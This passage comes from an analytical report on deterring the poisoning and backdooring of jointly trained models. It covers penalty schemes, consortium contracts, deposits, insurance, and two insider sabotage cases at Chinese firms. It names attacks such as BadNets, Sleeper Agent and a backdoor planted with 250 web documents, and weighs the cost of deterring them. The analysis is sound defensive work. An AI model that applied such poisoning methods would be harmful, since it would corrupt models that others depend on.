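A contributor's gain from poisoning depends on whether it competes with the others. Hospitals in different cities may have little reason to spoil one another's diagnoses, but companies that sell competing products have a reason to harm one another's models. Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues (2023) find in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* that a rational competitor can have reason to distort its updates so strongly that the joint training fails.

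Suppose ten firms each send a number to a server, which returns the average. If Firm 7 adds 50 to its number, the average rises by 5. Firm 7 knows this and subtracts 5 to recover the correct average, so the change harms only its nine rivals, who use the wrong one.

Dorner and colleagues propose penalizing each firm according to how far its report is from the others' reports. If the penalty is the squared distance and the other firms average 20, Firm 7 receives a penalty of 1 for an honest report of 21. Adding 50 to the report would raise the penalty to 51², or 2,601. With suitable penalties, honesty becomes the best choice for every firm. The penalty applies in every round, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a failure in the finished model.

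However, the penalties would do little to deter backdoors, because an attacker can often plant one with updates that look similar to everyone else's. Honest firms with unusual data would also face larger penalties, since an honest report of 30 would bring a penalty of 100 units. To set the penalties, someone also has to compare the individual reports, which secure aggregation is supposed to hide.

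### Contracts, deposits and insurance

Competitors have trained models together. In the MELLODDY project, which ran from 2019 to 2022, ten pharmaceutical companies jointly trained models that predict the properties of possible drugs, without showing one another their compounds. In the AI Structural Biology consortium, drug companies including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson use software from Apheris to improve a joint model of how drug molecules bind to proteins. Neither consortium appears to have published its contract, so outsiders can't tell what would happen to a member that poisoned the model.

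DESCA, a template that many EU-funded research projects use for their agreements, gives some idea of ordinary terms. The version for the Horizon 2020 programme lets the partners give a member 30 days to fix a breach. If the breach is substantial and continues, they may end the member's participation. The template limits each member's liability to one or two times its share of the project's costs, except for wilful acts and gross negligence.

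Such a limit would weaken deterrence when the arbiter can trace the data but can't prove intent. If Hospital 7's share of the costs were $500,000, it would owe at most $1 million unless the others could show that it acted wilfully or with gross negligence. That is far below the $6.7 million needed to deter even the BadNets attack.

Expulsion can cost a member more than damages would. If the model were worth $2 million a year to Hospital 7, expulsion with four years left would cost it $8 million, which is enough to deter it from using BadNets but not Sleeper Agent. In the final year, expulsion would cost only $2 million. The MELLODDY consortium lasted three years. If a backdoor takes a year to discover, one planted in a consortium's last year might be found only after the consortium had ended, too late to expel the member responsible.

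A deposit avoids this problem if the consortium holds it long enough after training. It also spares the other members from having to collect damages. But a $19 million deposit from each of ten hospitals would tie up $190 million. Deposits against cheating are common in cryptographic proposals, but there seems to be no public example of a data consortium that requires one against poisoning.

Insurance mainly compensates victims. Insurers generally refuse to cover a policyholder's own deliberate wrongdoing, so a guilty hospital could not count on a payout. Cover for honest mistakes could reassure a hospital worried about joining. It might also make the hospital less careful, unless the insurer required precautions such as separate logins and checks on suppliers' data.

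There appears to be no public case of a confidential consortium tracing poisoning to a member and punishing that member. This could mean that the threat of punishment deters poisoning, but it could equally mean that few members ever wanted to poison a model, that nobody noticed the attacks, or that consortia settled cases privately.

### Two insider cases in China

The closest public cases involve insiders at a single company. In October 2024, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance said rumours that the interference had cost millions of dollars and affected more than 8,000 graphics processors were "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

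ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court, accusing him of altering code to disrupt training. It demanded a public apology, 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages and 20,000 yuan for expenses (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*).

The outcome became widely known only in October 2026, through Tian's interview with Bloomberg. According to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays Bloomberg's report, the court found that he had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had demanded. He also lost all his wages. Tian admitted that he had acted wrongly and said he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. A ByteDance spokesperson did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about Tian's dismissal.

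The payment is about $75,000 at IT之家's exchange rate. Tian has since founded a company that has raised almost $30 million and investors value at $200 million, so the affair evidently did not end his career in AI. One case can't show whether the lawsuit discouraged others. This case is also weak evidence about tracing, because ByteDance was dealing with its own intern on its own computers, and the reports mention no poisoned data.

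Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports on a second case, which prosecutors described as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. In September 2024, an engineer surnamed Wang used an old login to enter a server that his department had been told to leave, and deleted 89 terabytes of another department's data, including material for training models. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. A higher court rejected his appeal.

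Wang claimed he thought the data were no longer needed. But investigators found messages in which he had promised an acquaintance the use of his employer's computing power, and they concluded he had deleted the files to make room for the acquaintance's model. More than a month after the deletion, he wrote that he would dare to do it again. He had used his own account, which made him easy to identify, but this doesn't seem to have worried him.

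The company noticed the deletion after 17 hours because its training system stopped working. A backdoor does not stop training, so it would be much less likely to be discovered. In both cases, the company also employed the person responsible, whereas a consortium does not employ its members' staff.

### Whom a sanction can reach

The prospect of being traced matters only to someone whom the consortium, a court or an employer can punish.

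| Source of the poison | Whom a sanction can reach | What weakens the deterrent |
|---|---|---|
| A named partner | The organisation, through its contract | Limits on liability and the difficulty of proving intent |
| An insider at a partner | The employee, and perhaps the employer | A grievance may matter more to the employee than the risk |
| An intruder | Often only the partner whose key the intruder stole | The intruder may be unknown or abroad |
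| A foreign state | The state, if other governments are willing to act | The consortium has no power over it |
| An anonymous source | Usually nobody | The attacker can return under another name |

Fining a hospital would not deter an intruder who had taken over its account, a possibility Rose and colleagues allow for. The threat of a fine would give all the hospitals a reason to protect their keys and check who can edit their scans, but only if the consortium excused those that had taken the agreed precautions. If it fined every hospital whose account an intruder had used, careful hospitals would pay as much as careless ones.

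States are harder to deter because they are better at hiding and more difficult to punish. In 1998, US investigators at first blamed Iraq for break-ins at military computers, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. According to Baliga and colleagues, the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga and colleagues advise defenders to threaten the attackers who are easiest to deter, those whose attacks are easy to attribute or who respond most to the threat of punishment. In a consortium, these are the named partners, who have signed a contract and have a reputation to lose.

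The threat of being traced hardly deters attackers who poison text on the public web. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and an attacker could publish that many under false names without signing a contract or paying a deposit. Tracing would still help with repair. Shan and colleagues point out that it can lead a developer to an unreliable data supplier or a breached server, and the developer can drop the supplier or secure the server without identifying the attacker.
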